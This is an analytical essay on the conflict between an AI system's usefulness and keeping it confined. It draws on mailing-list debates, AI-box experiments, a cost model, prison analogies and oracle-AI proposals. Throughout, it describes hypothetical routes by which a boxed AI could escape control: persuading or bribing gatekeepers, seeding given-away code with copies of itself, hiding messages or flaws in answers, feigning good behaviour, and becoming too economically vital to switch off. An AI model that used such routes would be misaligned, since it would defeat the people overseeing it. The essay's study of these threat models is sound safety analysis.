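# The tension between an AI system's usefulness and its confinement

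## The prisoner comparison and the argument from usefulness

Confinement, also called "containment" or "boxing", means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect from outside the system. A developer can run the system on a computer without a network connection, let only a few people read its output, or prevent it from running programs and sending messages. None of these measures relies on the system's good behaviour. Alignment, by contrast, is the attempt to build systems whose own goals people would approve of. Confinement appeals most to those who doubt that alignment has worked.

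Engineers have two standard ways to confine a system. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. An air gap separates a computer or network from all outside networks, including the internet. Neither closes every channel, meaning every route by which a confined system can affect the world. Channels include network connections, tools such as programs the system can run, and text on a screen that somebody reads and acts on.

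AI systems differ in how many channels they need to do their work. An oracle only answers questions. A tool AI, such as a route planner, gives information or proposals and leaves every action to a person. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. If asked to arrange a holiday, for example, it books the flights. Deployment means putting any of these models to use, whether by customers or inside the company that built it. A developer with doubts about a model can choose a limited release, which gives only selected users access to the model or to its most dangerous abilities. Such doubts are greatest for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

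Closing a channel usually makes a system safer but less useful, and developers build systems to be useful. A long-running argument holds that confinement gradually weakens and eventually fails because the system is valuable to people outside, whether or not it does anything to escape.

### Why prisons hold

Societies have long held intelligent people who want to leave, and mostly they succeed. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that the user Byzantine Laser opened on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, one participant relayed a colleague's suggestion that real prisoners are a counterexample to fears about boxed AI. Plenty of prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet very few get out that way. A prisoner has to persuade a system of rules and people, which is much harder than persuading one guard. The system can also check jailers' decisions and punish jailers who are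 disloyal.

Byzantine Laser added that layers of security can deter a guard from helping a prisoner escape. A guard on the cell block must still get the prisoner past a colleague at the front door who has no attachment to him, and a guard who foresees this is less likely to try. Under the same design for AI, people with little or no contact with the system would control the computers and their outside links.

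The discussion took place on a game forum, and nobody there was doing research. The most relevant reply came from another participant, who said the difficulty arises only if somebody wants to use the AI. Anyone who merely wants to imprison it can store it on a hard drive and never run it. The participant added that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without holding the keys, and proposed that whoever talks to the AI should likewise be unable to release it. Someone replied that an AI may get out even if nobody deliberately releases it, because somebody could run a program it wrote on a computer with internet access, follow its harmless-looking advice, or build something it designed.

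A prison faces little of this tension. Keeping people in prison deprives society of their work and company, but for most prisoners, the people who decide on release miss neither. A developer that left a finished model on a hard drive would have wasted its training budget.

### The argument in four premises

The reasoning can be set out as follows.

1. Prisons work partly because society forgoes little by keeping the door shut. Most of the loss falls on prisoners and their families, who have no say over the lock.
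2. Developers build an AI system for its output. The system earns back its cost only when its answers or actions reach somebody.
3. Every restriction on that output therefore has an opportunity cost: the value that people give up by keeping the system confined, as distinct from the money they spend on confining it. This cost grows with the system's capability.
4. The people who bear the cost press for release, and some of them have power over the lock.

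If all four hold, the pressure to loosen confinement rises as systems become more capable. This is unfortunate because more capable systems also need confinement more.

The word "partly" matters in the first premise because low opportunity cost is only one of several reasons that prisons work. They also work because a prisoner has only one body and thinks at about the speed of the guards. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still think that walls and guards explain most of a prison's success.

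The third premise's claim that the loss from confinement grows goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, which the philosopher David Chalmers discusses in *The Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. If anything like this is possible, the value of a confined system has no obvious limit.

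But the pressure to lift a particular restriction depends on how much value the next channel would add, which can stay small even as the system's total value grows. Suppose a text-only system already supplies nearly everything its customers want. A network connection would then add little, and the pressure to grant one would be weak however capable the system had become. Defenders of confinement make a similar claim when they argue that a boxed system that proposed new drugs or materials would still earn enormous sums. Whether the remaining channels are worth much is a factual question, and the answer varies by use.

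On the fourth premise, people press for many things they do not get, and those who would suffer from an accident may press the other way. The argument works only if supporters of release are richer, better organised, or closer to the decision than its opponents. A customer knows what she is losing this month without the missing feature, but someone who might be harmed in an accident usually does not know she is at risk, and the accident may never happen.

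### Wales's guarded visit and Feynman's reply

The best statement of this pressure comes from a June 2001 discussion of an "Effective(?) AI Jail" on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences. Jimmy Wales, who had co-founded Wikipedia five months earlier, described a test. A superintelligence is confined to a box. Its designer has done his best to make it "Friendly", the list's term for safe and well disposed towards people, but he may have made a mistake. Wales goes into the box for thirty minutes to talk to it. He has no key, so persuading him to unlock the door would achieve nothing. He carries a gun with eleven rounds so that he can destroy the machine's processor.

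Carl Feynman, another subscriber, replied on 15 June. He granted that a superintelligence is easy to keep in a box if the owner never means to let it out. But he argued that an effective jail for an AI has to be able to release the inmate, since the point of holding it is to learn whether it deserves release. That leaves the question of when the owner should let it out.

He then told a story in which everyone is suspicious of the machine, but it still gets out. The machine is pleasant throughout and never asks to leave. The first visitor comes away with stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second with advice that saves her marriage. A mathematician gets a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. A fourth visitor gets spiritual insights and uses them to found a mass movement, and a fifth gets the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia.

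Then the visitors come back with requests. The billionaire offers five billion dollars to have the machine run a mutual fund. The reconciled wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the mathematician wants to correspond with it. The spiritual leader's followers demand personal guidance and announce a peaceful vigil on the owner's lawn until they get it. The pharmacologist asks for a brain scanner, a chemistry laboratory and patients so that the machine can work on other mental illnesses. If the owner still refuses, Feynman asked, will the board of directors refuse too, and will the system administrator who has walked off with a backup tape, the crowd outside or the government?

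So the owner gives in. Before long the machine controls billions of dollars, thousands of people trust it, and it has an organised following. Feynman wrote that this is fine as long as the machine stays nice, but an irreparable catastrophe if it does not. He advised building the system Friendly in the first place, since no jail could hold a superintelligence for long once people outside really wanted to talk to it.

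Wales's precautions do not address any of this. The missing key stops a visitor from opening the door on the spot, but Feynman's visitors go home and petition the owner. The gun works only against a machine that misbehaves during the visit. The administrator with the tape has no counterpart in a prison, because nobody can carry off a copy of a prisoner.

The happy visits are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A Friendly machine would give good advice in the box, but so would a patient unfriendly one that wanted to get out. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner starts out thinking the two equally likely, and that each kind would be certain to behave well on all five visits. The odds are still even after the fifth visit, so the visits have greatly increased the demand for release without adding any evidence that release is safe.

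Feynman's story depends on what visitors may carry out, which Wales's sketch leaves unsettled. In the story, visitors leave the box with stock tips, proofs and chemical formulas, so a lot of information leaves from the first day. An owner who searched visitors and wiped their notes would face no mob on the lawn, but he would also have no cure for schizophrenia. The story is a thought experiment that shows how boards and governments could give way without anyone being tricked, but it is not evidence that they do.

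### Escape is a separate argument

Feynman believed that a superintelligence might well be able to control human minds. He deliberately left this out of his example because some readers would not accept it, and he pointed out that the example needed "no spooky mental control of humans". Discussions of boxing often confuse mind control with the older argument about escape, which does not depend on it.

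In December 1998 Brian Atkins (1998), in the mailing-list message *Re: Singularity*, imagined a corporation that builds a superintelligent "slave" to take down its rivals. The company keeps the machine in a secure room, off the internet, with strict procedures for the staff who handle it. Atkins thought this should contain it. He was answering Billy Brown, who had argued that confinement would fail because no one had ever written an operating system without a serious security problem, and a superintelligence would be a far better programmer than the humans who had built its sandbox. Brown added that it could talk or bribe someone into releasing it, give away valuable programs with seeds of itself inside, sue for its freedom as a person held in slavery, or win over the press.

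Vernor Vinge had reached a similar conclusion in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), arguing from a difference in thinking speed. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in their homes, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, over some years of his own time, could think of "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

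Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, tried to test the persuasion part. He described the set-up in *AI-Box Experiments* in July 2002. Someone who is sure that no AI could persuade him to let it out plays the gatekeeper, and Yudkowsky plays the AI. They talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper may decide beforehand to refuse everything. If he doesn't let the AI out, Yudkowsky pays him ten dollars. In the first two trials, the gatekeeper let the AI out. The rules kept the conversations secret, and participants in the Eclipse Phase thread complained that outsiders could not check what had happened or learn from it. Two unpublished conversations between people are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against the claim that a gatekeeper could always just say no.

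The escape argument is about what the AI can do to its guards, while Feynman's is about what outsiders want from the AI, so the two call for different remedies. Better sandboxes, trained gatekeepers and a rule that several people must agree to a release would help prevent an escape. They would not stop an owner who hears from customers and decides, with a clear mind and through the proper procedure, to release the AI, because the security system is meant to carry out such an order.

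The two arguments also apply at different times. A system needs unusual abilities and a wish to leave before it can escape by persuasion or clever programming. Demand only requires people to find the system useful, so it can weaken confinement even if the system has no goals of its own.

Some items on Brown's list fall between the two. For example, an AI that gives away valuable programs is using its usefulness as leverage. Atkins's corporation also has a problem that he did not mention. Its machine cannot take down commercial rivals from a sealed room unless its plans get out.

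### "Safe but useless"

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, and Nate Soares is its president. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, published on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall how they used to answer people who were sure that developers would keep an advanced AI locked away. They would reply that it is not hard to stop an AI from affecting the world if its computers are buried under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody is allowed near them. Such a system is "safe, but useless", because it cannot cure cancer or invent anything, which is what its builders want it to do.

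Yudkowsky and Soares now give a shorter answer, which is that developers won't confine their AIs. Companies connect their models to the internet and let them run code, with limits that outsiders regularly break, and smaller firms connect each new model to every tool they can find. An AI that reads its user's email and browses the web makes more money than one that does not, and it soon has far more interactions than people can monitor. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if one company did hold back, a more reckless competitor would overtake it. Customers and shareholders play the part of Feynman's crowd here, but the developer needs no persuading because it planned to give the AI outside access from the start.

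Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a box would fail even if a developer kept to it. In their example, the AI can talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its owners hope to obtain miraculous technology. To build what no human could have designed, Alice must carry out many steps that she does not understand, so the AI can act in the world through her. This difficulty remains even if Alice is entirely loyal to her employers, because following the AI's instructions is her job. Readers tend to take this as a claim about manipulation, and Yudkowsky and Soares do think that a sufficiently clever AI could manipulate her, but the argument does not depend on it.

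In the argument from usefulness, Feynman's owner faces pressure to open new channels but could in principle resist it. The Alice argument goes further, holding that using the output already amounts to letting the system act, even if the owner opens no new channels.

How far this argument applies depends on whether people can check the AI's output. If Alice receives a machine that no engineer can understand, using it does let the AI act through her. If she receives a proof that a simple program can verify line by line, the AI acts through her much less, and the choice is no longer between a useless system and an unsafe one. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, whose inventions people could inspect no better than an alien civilisation's machinery. The weaker systems that companies sell may allow more options between those extremes, and most proposals for confined but useful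 AI aim for that middle ground.

### The demand for supermax security

Others have used the prison comparison to argue for more confinement. Chris Said's *The El Chapo model of AI containment* (2023) starts from criminals who ran their businesses from prison. Lucky Luciano controlled the New York harbour from his cell. Joaquín Guzmán, the Mexican drug lord known as El Chapo, went on leading the Sinaloa cartel through surrogates and bribed nearly everyone in his prison until he could escape. A prisoner who can pay or frighten people outside can still act through them, and Said thought the same could be true of an AI.

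He then argued that the Mexican prison had been more secure than AI systems were in 2023. The prison limited El Chapo's conversations to a few people, whereas anyone on the internet could talk to an AI. Inmates had no internet access, but AI models had been trained on almost all of the internet and could still search it. There was also only one El Chapo, while some developers had begun to publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could copy and alter them. For a powerful agent that might be misaligned, Said demanded at least extremely limited access and no published weights. He asked why such a system should ever have weaker security than the supermax prison in Colorado that now holds El Chapo. He wanted reasons to be confident that weaker security *will* be enough, more than reasons why it *might* be.

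The comparison of dangers is hard to fault if the AI is as dangerous as Said supposes. But he leaves out the value lost through confinement. The United States loses almost nothing of value by keeping El Chapo in a concrete cell for the rest of his life. Confining a capable AI system the same way would sacrifice most of what it could earn or discover, and the people who would have to order its confinement are the ones who would lose the money.

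Said's own material supports the same conclusion. He borrows a scenario from the writer Holden Karnofsky in which companies hand ever more control to AI systems because doing so raises their share prices. This illustrates the fourth premise. El Chapo's prison failed to hold him because he had something to offer the people around him. The same prison would have held an ordinary inmate with nothing to pay.

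Said's view is compatible with the MIRI position, because he says what developers ought to do, and Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that they will not do it.

### A cost model for one developer

How strongly usefulness conflicts with safety depends on who bears the losses when something goes wrong. A small calculation with hypothetical figures quantifies this.

Suppose a developer is considering opening a new channel, such as internet access, for a model that has so far only answered in text. The channel would be worth G = $500 million a year, both to the developer and to society as a whole. A serious incident through it would cost society L = $100 billion. The developer would bear a share s = 10% of this, or $10 billion, through lawsuits, fines and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. Let p be the amount the channel adds to the yearly probability of such an incident.

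The developer expects to lose p × s × L a year from incidents and to gain G. It comes out ahead if

p < G / (sL) = $500 million / $10 billion = 5%.

Society counts the whole loss, so it should refuse the channel if

p > G / L = $500 million / $100 billion = 0.5%.

When p is between 0.5% and 5%, the developer opens a channel that society would be better off without. At p = 2%, for example, the developer expects to lose $200 million a year and gain $500 million, so it is $300 million ahead. Society expects to lose $2 billion for the same $500 million gain, which leaves it $1.5 billion behind. The developer makes this choice without having miscalculated or been deceived.

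| Case | G per year | s | Developer opens if p is below | Society should refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $500 million | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The gain doubles | $1 billion | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| A liability rule raises the share | $500 million | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The gain doubles under that rule | $1 billion | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| The developer bears the whole loss | $500 million | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

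When G doubles, as it might with a more capable model, both limits double. Some of the loosening that follows a rise in capability is therefore justified. For example, a channel with a risk of 0.8% is not worth the risk to society when G is $500 million, but it is when G is $1 billion. However, the range of risks at which the developer goes ahead against society's interest also widens, from 4.5 percentage points to 9, which illustrates the third premise. This calculation makes the optimistic assumption that the more capable model is no more dangerous than the old one.

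An incident can lead a developer to tighten confinement in two ways. First, it may raise the developer's estimate of the risk. A developer that raises p from 3% to 7% expects to lose $700 million a year, more than the channel earns, and closes it. If the channel earned $1 billion, the developer would leave it open. Second, the incident may raise s, because customers leave, courts award damages or legislators pass a liability rule. At s = 20% the developer's limit falls to 2.5%, so it closes a channel whose risk is still 3%. At s = 100% the developer's limit is the same as society's. The argument from usefulness therefore doesn't imply that confinement can only loosen.

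Closing the channel permanently costs $500 million a year, but closing it for two weeks costs about $19 million. A developer that would never accept permanent confinement might readily accept a short pause, so pauses are weaker evidence against the argument than they seem.

The developer will also pay for some safeguards. A safeguard that cut the yearly risk from 4% to 1% would save the developer an expected 3% of $10 billion, so the developer would spend up to $300 million a year on it. The same safeguard would be worth $3 billion a year to society.

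Some of the simplifications make the developer look better than it should, and others make it look worse. A company can lose no more than it owns. If this one is worth $10 billion, its limit stays at 5% however large L becomes, while society's limit falls towards zero. A liability rule would not help with the kind of disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. If the channel were worth $5 billion a year to society and only $500 million to the developer, both limits would be 5%, and if the benefit to society were any larger, the developer would be too cautious. The model also includes only one developer, and a rival ready to open the same channel would lower the value of refusing.

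The least reliable number is p, because nobody can look it up and the developer, who usually estimates it, has half a billion dollars a year at stake.

### What would count against the argument

The argument that pressure will eventually defeat a restriction is hard to disprove, because its defenders can count any restriction that fails as confirmation and say that any that holds just hasn't failed yet. Feynman's "for long" allows this defense because it sets no time limit, so the argument needs a stricter test.

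Restrictions that people kept or tightened even though the output was valuable would be evidence against the argument. To judge a case, we need to know how much was lost because of the restriction, who lost it, and whether the restriction held. A restriction on something nobody wanted isn't evidence either way. A case is stronger evidence if the party that controlled the restriction was also losing money because of it, and stronger still if the restricted output became more valuable while the restriction stayed in place. It is weaker evidence if the restriction lasted only a few weeks, or if the owner had found another way to sell nearly the same output.

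Loosening a restriction supports Feynman's argument only if the developer did it because customers, managers or governments wanted the output, while the evidence about safety had not changed. A developer that opens a channel after tests have shown the risk to be low is doing what the cost model recommends for society, so this does not support Feynman's argument.

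## Prisoners whose work was wanted

Prisons are expensive. The US government spent an average of $47,162 on each federal inmate in the 2024 financial year, according to the Bureau of Prisons' *Annual Determination of Average Cost of Incarceration Fee (COIF)* (2025). California's average for 2025–26 is much higher, at about $127,800, including $52,194 for security and $41,834 for health care, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California's Annual Average Cost to Incarcerate a Person*. *Overview of 2026–27 Enacted Corrections Budget*, by CURB, a group that campaigns for prison closures, cites an official estimate of $140,000 for 2026–27.

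So if society holds prisoners "cheaply", that can only mean that the opportunity cost is low. The cash cost gives a government a reason to release people, though a weaker one than the average cost per prisoner suggests. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that holding one fewer prisoner saves only about $21,500 a year, because the state still pays most of the guards while the prison stays open.

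*Captive Labor* (2022), a report by the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Chicago Law School's Global Human Rights Clinic, estimates that US prisoners produce over $2 billion in goods and over $9 billion in services a year. Spread over roughly 800,000 working prisoners, that is about $14,000 each, less than a third of what the federal government spends to hold one. Most of the services are cooking, cleaning and repairs for the prison itself, which the prison gets without releasing anyone and would need less of if it held fewer people. Society loses whatever more these prisoners would have produced in freedom, but they and their families bear most of that loss. The first premise of the argument from usefulness therefore holds for the ordinary prisoner, but it still needs testing on prisoners whose work outsiders badly wanted.

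### California's fire camps

During the Second World War, California's forestry service lost much of its workforce, and prisoners in 41 temporary camps filled the gap. *Conservation (Fire) Camps*, a page by the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation (CDCR), traces the present system to those camps. CDCR now runs 30 camps with the state fire agency, Cal Fire, and the Los Angeles County Fire Department. Prisoner crews clear strips of brush and timber with hand tools to stop an advancing fire, often on ground that bulldozers can't reach. By CDCR's count, they contributed 45.5% of all emergency response hours in 2025.

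In January 2025, more than 1,800 incarcerated firefighters lived in the camps, and about 800 of them were fighting the fires around Los Angeles. They earned $5.80 to $10.24 a day, plus $1 an hour during emergencies (CalMatters, 2025). An October 2025 law raised the emergency rate to $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum wage. IVN's *California's "Fair Pay" for Incarcerated Firefighters Hides Some Uncomfortable Math* describes another bill that gives $50,000 to the family of anyone who dies on duty.

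Capital & Main, a California news site, reported an older CDCR estimate that the camps save taxpayers $90 million to $100 million a year. If the camps held about 4,000 people at the time, as they did in the mid-2010s, that is roughly $25,000 per prisoner. California spent about $49,000 to hold a prisoner in 2010–11. So even this work, which the state plainly wanted, was probably worth less than the cost of holding the workers.

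Custody in the camps is light. Most camps have no fence, according to the California Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's Processes and Procedures* (2024). Staff formally count the prisoners at least four times a day and check on those who are working every hour. At a fire, only unarmed Cal Fire captains supervise them.

Of the 51 escapes the Inspector General counted from 2019 to 2023, 43 were from camps, seven from lightly fenced units on prison grounds, and one from a secure prison. The total prison population never fell below 92,000 in those years, so escapes from secure prisons were very rare. Eleven people escaped from the camps in 2023, or about one in 160 if the camps held about as many people then as in January 2025.

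The state has caught 99% of them since 1977, according to a CDCR (2026) notice about a man who left a camp on 9 May 2026 and whom agents caught three days later. Miguel Banuelos was still free when CDCR published *Incarcerated Person Remains At Large After Walking Away* (2026). He had left a camp in Nevada County on 4 July. Mexican police caught him in Tijuana two days later, but a magistrate there released him on 10 July.

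### Low-risk prisoners or wanted work?

The camps can do without fences largely because of which prisoners CDCR sends there. It generally bars people with certain sexual or violent offences, people serving life, and anyone with more than eight years left. It permanently excludes anyone who has escaped from a secure prison, used force in an escape, or talked of wanting to escape. Those who qualify have a lot to lose by leaving, including the relative freedom of the camp and a release date that isn't far off. CDCR told the Inspector General that most escapees are worried about a family emergency or a troubled relationship, and staff may move a prisoner with such problems to a secure facility.

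Prisoners who pass a similar screening also work as janitors and groundskeepers in the units on prison grounds, where the usual barrier is a single non-electric fence. This work is not valuable enough to justify lighter security, so the light custody must follow from the prisoners' classification. People stay in the camps largely because of their own good sense, which is closer to relying on an AI's alignment than to confining it.

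But the demand for crews has also led California to consider loosening the rules for choosing them. In 2011, under a court order to reduce overcrowding, the state began keeping lower-level offenders in county jails, which removed many of the people the camps had relied on. The number of prisoner firefighters fell from about 4,400 to 3,800. CBS News' *California may allow violent inmates to fight fires*, an Associated Press story from October 2015, reported that CDCR responded by proposing to admit prisoners with convictions for violence if years of good behaviour had lowered their security level. The department also proposed raising the limit on time left to serve from five years to seven. The president of the state firefighters' union objected on behalf of the captains who would be alone with these prisoners, and a state senator called the plan "unconscionable".

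CDCR dropped the part about violent convictions within days. It then admitted that such prisoners had been fighting fires since at least the 1990s. The Observer-Reporter's *California now says violent inmates have long fought fires* reports that 1,441 of the 3,732 firefighters had been convicted of a crime that state law classes as violent. A spokesman said he was not sure why the department had first let them in. Cal Fire and the union whose members supervised the crews said they hadn't known.

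The limit on time left later rose, and it is eight years in CDCR's *Youth Offender Camp Pilot Program*. This is the clearest loosening in the record, and the shortage of crews is the most likely reason for it. In 2015 the Associated Press reported an average of nine escapes from the camps a year. The Inspector General's figures for 2019 to 2023 give nearly the same average, although the crews had shrunk by about half by the end of that period. The rate per prisoner therefore seems to have risen, possibly because of the higher limit. I would trust this comparison less if the older average came from the same records that the Inspector General later criticised. Four of the 13 escapes in 2023 were missing from the log that CDCR had called its most accurate.

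However, the state gave up a lot by keeping the other rules. CDCR's *Conservation Camp Program* (2015), a brochure, lists 3,900 people in camps with room for 4,522. By August 2024 the camps were running at half capacity or less, according to *CDCR expands fire camp to youth offenders* (Gerhartsreiter, 2024), which was reported from inside San Quentin prison. California could have filled the bunks by admitting riskier prisoners. Instead it closed camps, invited counties to send low-level offenders from their jails, and started a pilot programme for younger prisoners, even though fires were not getting rarer in those years. The people exposed to the risk also had a union and a senator to speak for them, whereas under the fourth premise such people usually lack advocates.

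One escape shows a subtler way in which useful work weakens custody, by dividing control between agencies. An officer skipped required counts, and at the evening meal staff counted another man with the same surname twice. The escapee had a head start of at least ten hours, in a truck whose GPS tracking somebody had switched off. The truck belonged to Cal Fire, which used the prisoners' labour, but CDCR was responsible for custody and had to find him. CDCR told the Inspector General that it had no access to Cal Fire's tracking data after hours and that the camps could do nothing about it. Two years later, the problem had still not been fixed.

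### When wanted work keeps people in

Feynman's story assumes that people who want a prisoner's output will press for his release. In 2014 California argued the reverse.

Prisoners in the fire camps earned two days off their sentence for each day served. In February 2014, federal judges trying to reduce overcrowding ordered the state to offer the same credit to other minimum-custody prisoners, but only where this would not "deplete participation in fire camps". The Prison Law Office (2015), which represents prisoners, has published the order. If every low-risk prisoner could earn the credit by mopping floors, fewer would volunteer to fight fires for it. The state's lawyers relied on this exception in *Defs.' Opp'n to Pls.' Mot. to Enforce* (2014), warning that wider credits "would severely impact fire camp participation" during a severe drought.

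The state also argued that if minimum-custody prisoners went home early, it would have to pull others off the fire crews to replace them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State ordered to complete parole program plan by Dec. 1* (2014). Minimum-custody prisoners worked as janitors, groundskeepers and kitchen staff for 8 to 37 cents an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judges order California to expand prison releases* (2014). The prisoners' lawyers answered that the state could hire public employees.

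In an order on the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, the court said it was unclear whether the credits would have the effect the state thought likely, and asked for more facts. According to Prison Legal News, the state gave way that December. By June 2015, the Prison Law Office was telling prisoners in *California's Prison Crowding Reduction Plans and Credit Laws* (2015) about credits for everyone in minimum custody. The state's attempt to keep the labour thus failed within a year, but only because a court intervened.

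### The sharashkas

The Soviet security police put arrested scientists and engineers to work at their own professions in laboratories and design offices inside the prison system, which prisoners called sharashkas. An early one opened in Moscow's Butyrka prison in 1929. Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitri Grigorovich designed the I-5 fighter there, and the state freed both men in 1931, after the aircraft had flown successfully.

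Leonid Kerber, an aviation engineer, described a later bureau in a memoir published in English as *Stalin's Aviation Gulag* (1996). He worked there under Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer. The police had arrested Tupolev in October 1937 and forced him to confess to crimes against the state. In 1939 they moved him and his fellow prisoners into his own former design building in Moscow. The prisoners slept in dormitories under guard, worked behind barred windows, and exercised in a cage on the roof.

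People and information had to move in and out of the prison for this to work. The police brought in engineers from camps and other prisons, many of them named on a list of arrested specialists that Tupolev had drawn up. The air force supplied its requirements, and free draughtsmen and engineers came in each morning and went home at night. Drawings went out to a factory, and guards escorted prisoners to the workshops and the airfield when a prototype needed them.

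The officers in charge could not judge a wing design, so they relied on air force specialists, who inspected full-size mock-ups, and on test pilots, who flew the prototypes. The prisoners still had some influence over what the state built. Kerber recalls that Lavrenty Beria, the head of the security police, wanted a four-engined dive bomber. Tupolev thought it was a bad idea and argued for a smaller, twin-engined aircraft. That aircraft, later called the Tu-2, first flew in January 1941.

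In return the prisoners got decent food, beds with sheets, technical books and, eventually, visits from their families. They also knew that the alternative was a labour camp. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, had nearly died in a gold-mining camp in Kolyma, in the far north-east. A new hearing in 1940 found him guilty again but reduced his sentence from ten years to eight, and the police then moved him to Tupolev's bureau. His conviction stood, so his treatment did not improve because anyone had found him harmless. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn worked on secure telephones at the Marfino sharashka in the late 1940s, and in 1950 the authorities sent him to a labour camp in Kazakhstan.

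The state tended to free these engineers after they had delivered their work. Vladimir Petlyakov, who led another team in the same building, was released in 1940, after his high-altitude fighter had flown and the air force had asked him to turn it into a dive bomber, the Pe-2. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of them. Tupolev was freed in July 1941, a month after the German invasion, and Korolev in July 1944, after he had worked on rocket engines for aircraft at another prison bureau in Kazan. Courts did not clear Tupolev until 1955 or Korolev until 1957, so each man left prison while still officially guilty, a kind of loosening that supports Feynman.

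There are two reasons for caution. First, the charges were false, and the police were in a position to know it because they had extracted the confessions, so releasing these men may have seemed less risky than the convictions imply. Second, the best-remembered prisoners are the designers whose aircraft flew. Many other specialists served out their sentences in the sharashkas, however useful they were.

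### What the captor keeps after release

California resisted releasing prisoners earlier because those it freed would stop cutting firebreaks for a few dollars a day. After the Soviet state freed Tupolev, he kept designing bombers for it, which he could do for no one else, and presumably did so more willingly. Whether a prisoner's valuable work shortens or prolongs custody seems to depend on what the captor keeps after release. An AI developer is closer to the Soviet position, since it still owns the model after release and can sell much more of its output.

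Before release, though, both captors found ways to use the prisoners' work while keeping them in custody. California accepted weak barriers and relied on choosing people who were unlikely to run. The Soviet police kept the barriers and built a prison designed for the work, with its own library, staff who were not prisoners, outside inspectors and escorted trips to the airfield. That arrangement lasted in various forms from about 1930 until after Stalin's death in 1953, and it produced some of the country's most valuable military equipment. A captor can therefore keep prisoners confined and still get valuable work from them, if it is willing to pay for a special prison and wait for the results.

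The comparison with prisoners is weaker for software. A developer can keep one copy of a model under guard while thousands of others serve customers, and if someone steals a copy, nobody can bring it back the way California brings back prisoners who walk away, because the thief can copy it again. Tupolev's team took well over a year to get a bomber into the air, which left the inspectors plenty of time. A model can produce a long program in minutes, so it loses much of its value if people must read everything first. A bomber is also fairly easy to test, because the pilot tends to notice its faults, whereas a program can pass its tests and still contain a flaw that somebody put there on purpose, and advice on strategy or policy may take years to prove wrong.

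## Designs for an AI that only answers questions

Proposals for an oracle would keep an AI system confined and let its owner take only its answers. The Soviet police did something similar when they got good aircraft out of prisoners by designing a prison around the work and letting outsiders inspect the results. The oracle proposals are designs on paper, though one includes a small experiment, so they can't show whether an owner would resist customers' pressure to loosen the restrictions. But they are specific enough for us to work out how much each restriction would reduce the system's usefulness.

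The fullest early treatment of an AI that only answers questions was *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all then at Oxford. They warned that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains the attraction of an oracle. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to share their values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. The oracle's builders would therefore have far less to specify.

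### Which restrictions cost the customer anything

The physical restrictions in the companion paper barely reduce an oracle's usefulness, because its customers only need to read text. The owner can put the computer in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, bury the cage in a concrete bunker, surround it with explosives and give the machine no moving parts to control. Simple barriers are better than sophisticated ones, since an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break through a wall. The dozen metres of concrete that Yudkowsky and Soares described make an AI useless only because nobody may go near it. If a cable carried text through the concrete, the owner could still sell the AI's answers.

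Limits on the answers reduce the oracle's usefulness more. The paper suggests allowing only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt to manipulate the staff. A customer who wants a number between 0 and 999 then has to ask about ten questions, because each answer halves the range. She still needs the same amount of information, and every extra question gives the oracle another chance to pass on a hidden message. The owner can also reset the oracle after each run so that it cannot pursue a plan over many answers, but the customer then has to explain her problem from the beginning every time.

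Even an oracle in a perfect box can influence people through its answers. Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five games and persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three, and the paper argues that a real oracle would probably be much more persuasive. Such an oracle could offer a gatekeeper a world without poverty or disease, so an altruistic gatekeeper is no safer than a greedy one. It could also supply brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw. Limiting the length of its answers would not stop it from steering human development, because it could do so with true answers to yes-or-no questions.

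The companion paper also mentions that, without persuading anyone, an oracle could become so important to the economy that people "dare not turn it off, whatever it does". Feynman's crowd wanted the owner to open new channels, but here he opens none and becomes unable to close the one he has. The visitor with the gun in Wales's test could still shoot, but doing so would stop a large part of the economy.

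The paper's remaining safeguards are meant to catch a dishonest oracle. In the most practical one, people ask only questions that they could solve themselves given enough time, and then check a random selection of the answers. If they check a thousand answers and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. This works well against carelessness, but it would probably miss a rare, deliberate lie. If one answer in 100,000 is a deliberate lie, checking 1,000 answers gives a 1% chance of finding one.

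This safeguard also limits what the owner can sell to quick answers to questions that people could have solved slowly. That covers a great deal of paid work but excludes Feynman's cure for schizophrenia if no human could have found it. Another safeguard is to put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie works only if they all tell the same one. The owner then pays for several systems to get one answer. According to the paper, such checks are probably too uncertain to rely on, and work on the oracle's motivations is more promising.

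### A forecaster that earns nothing from its readers

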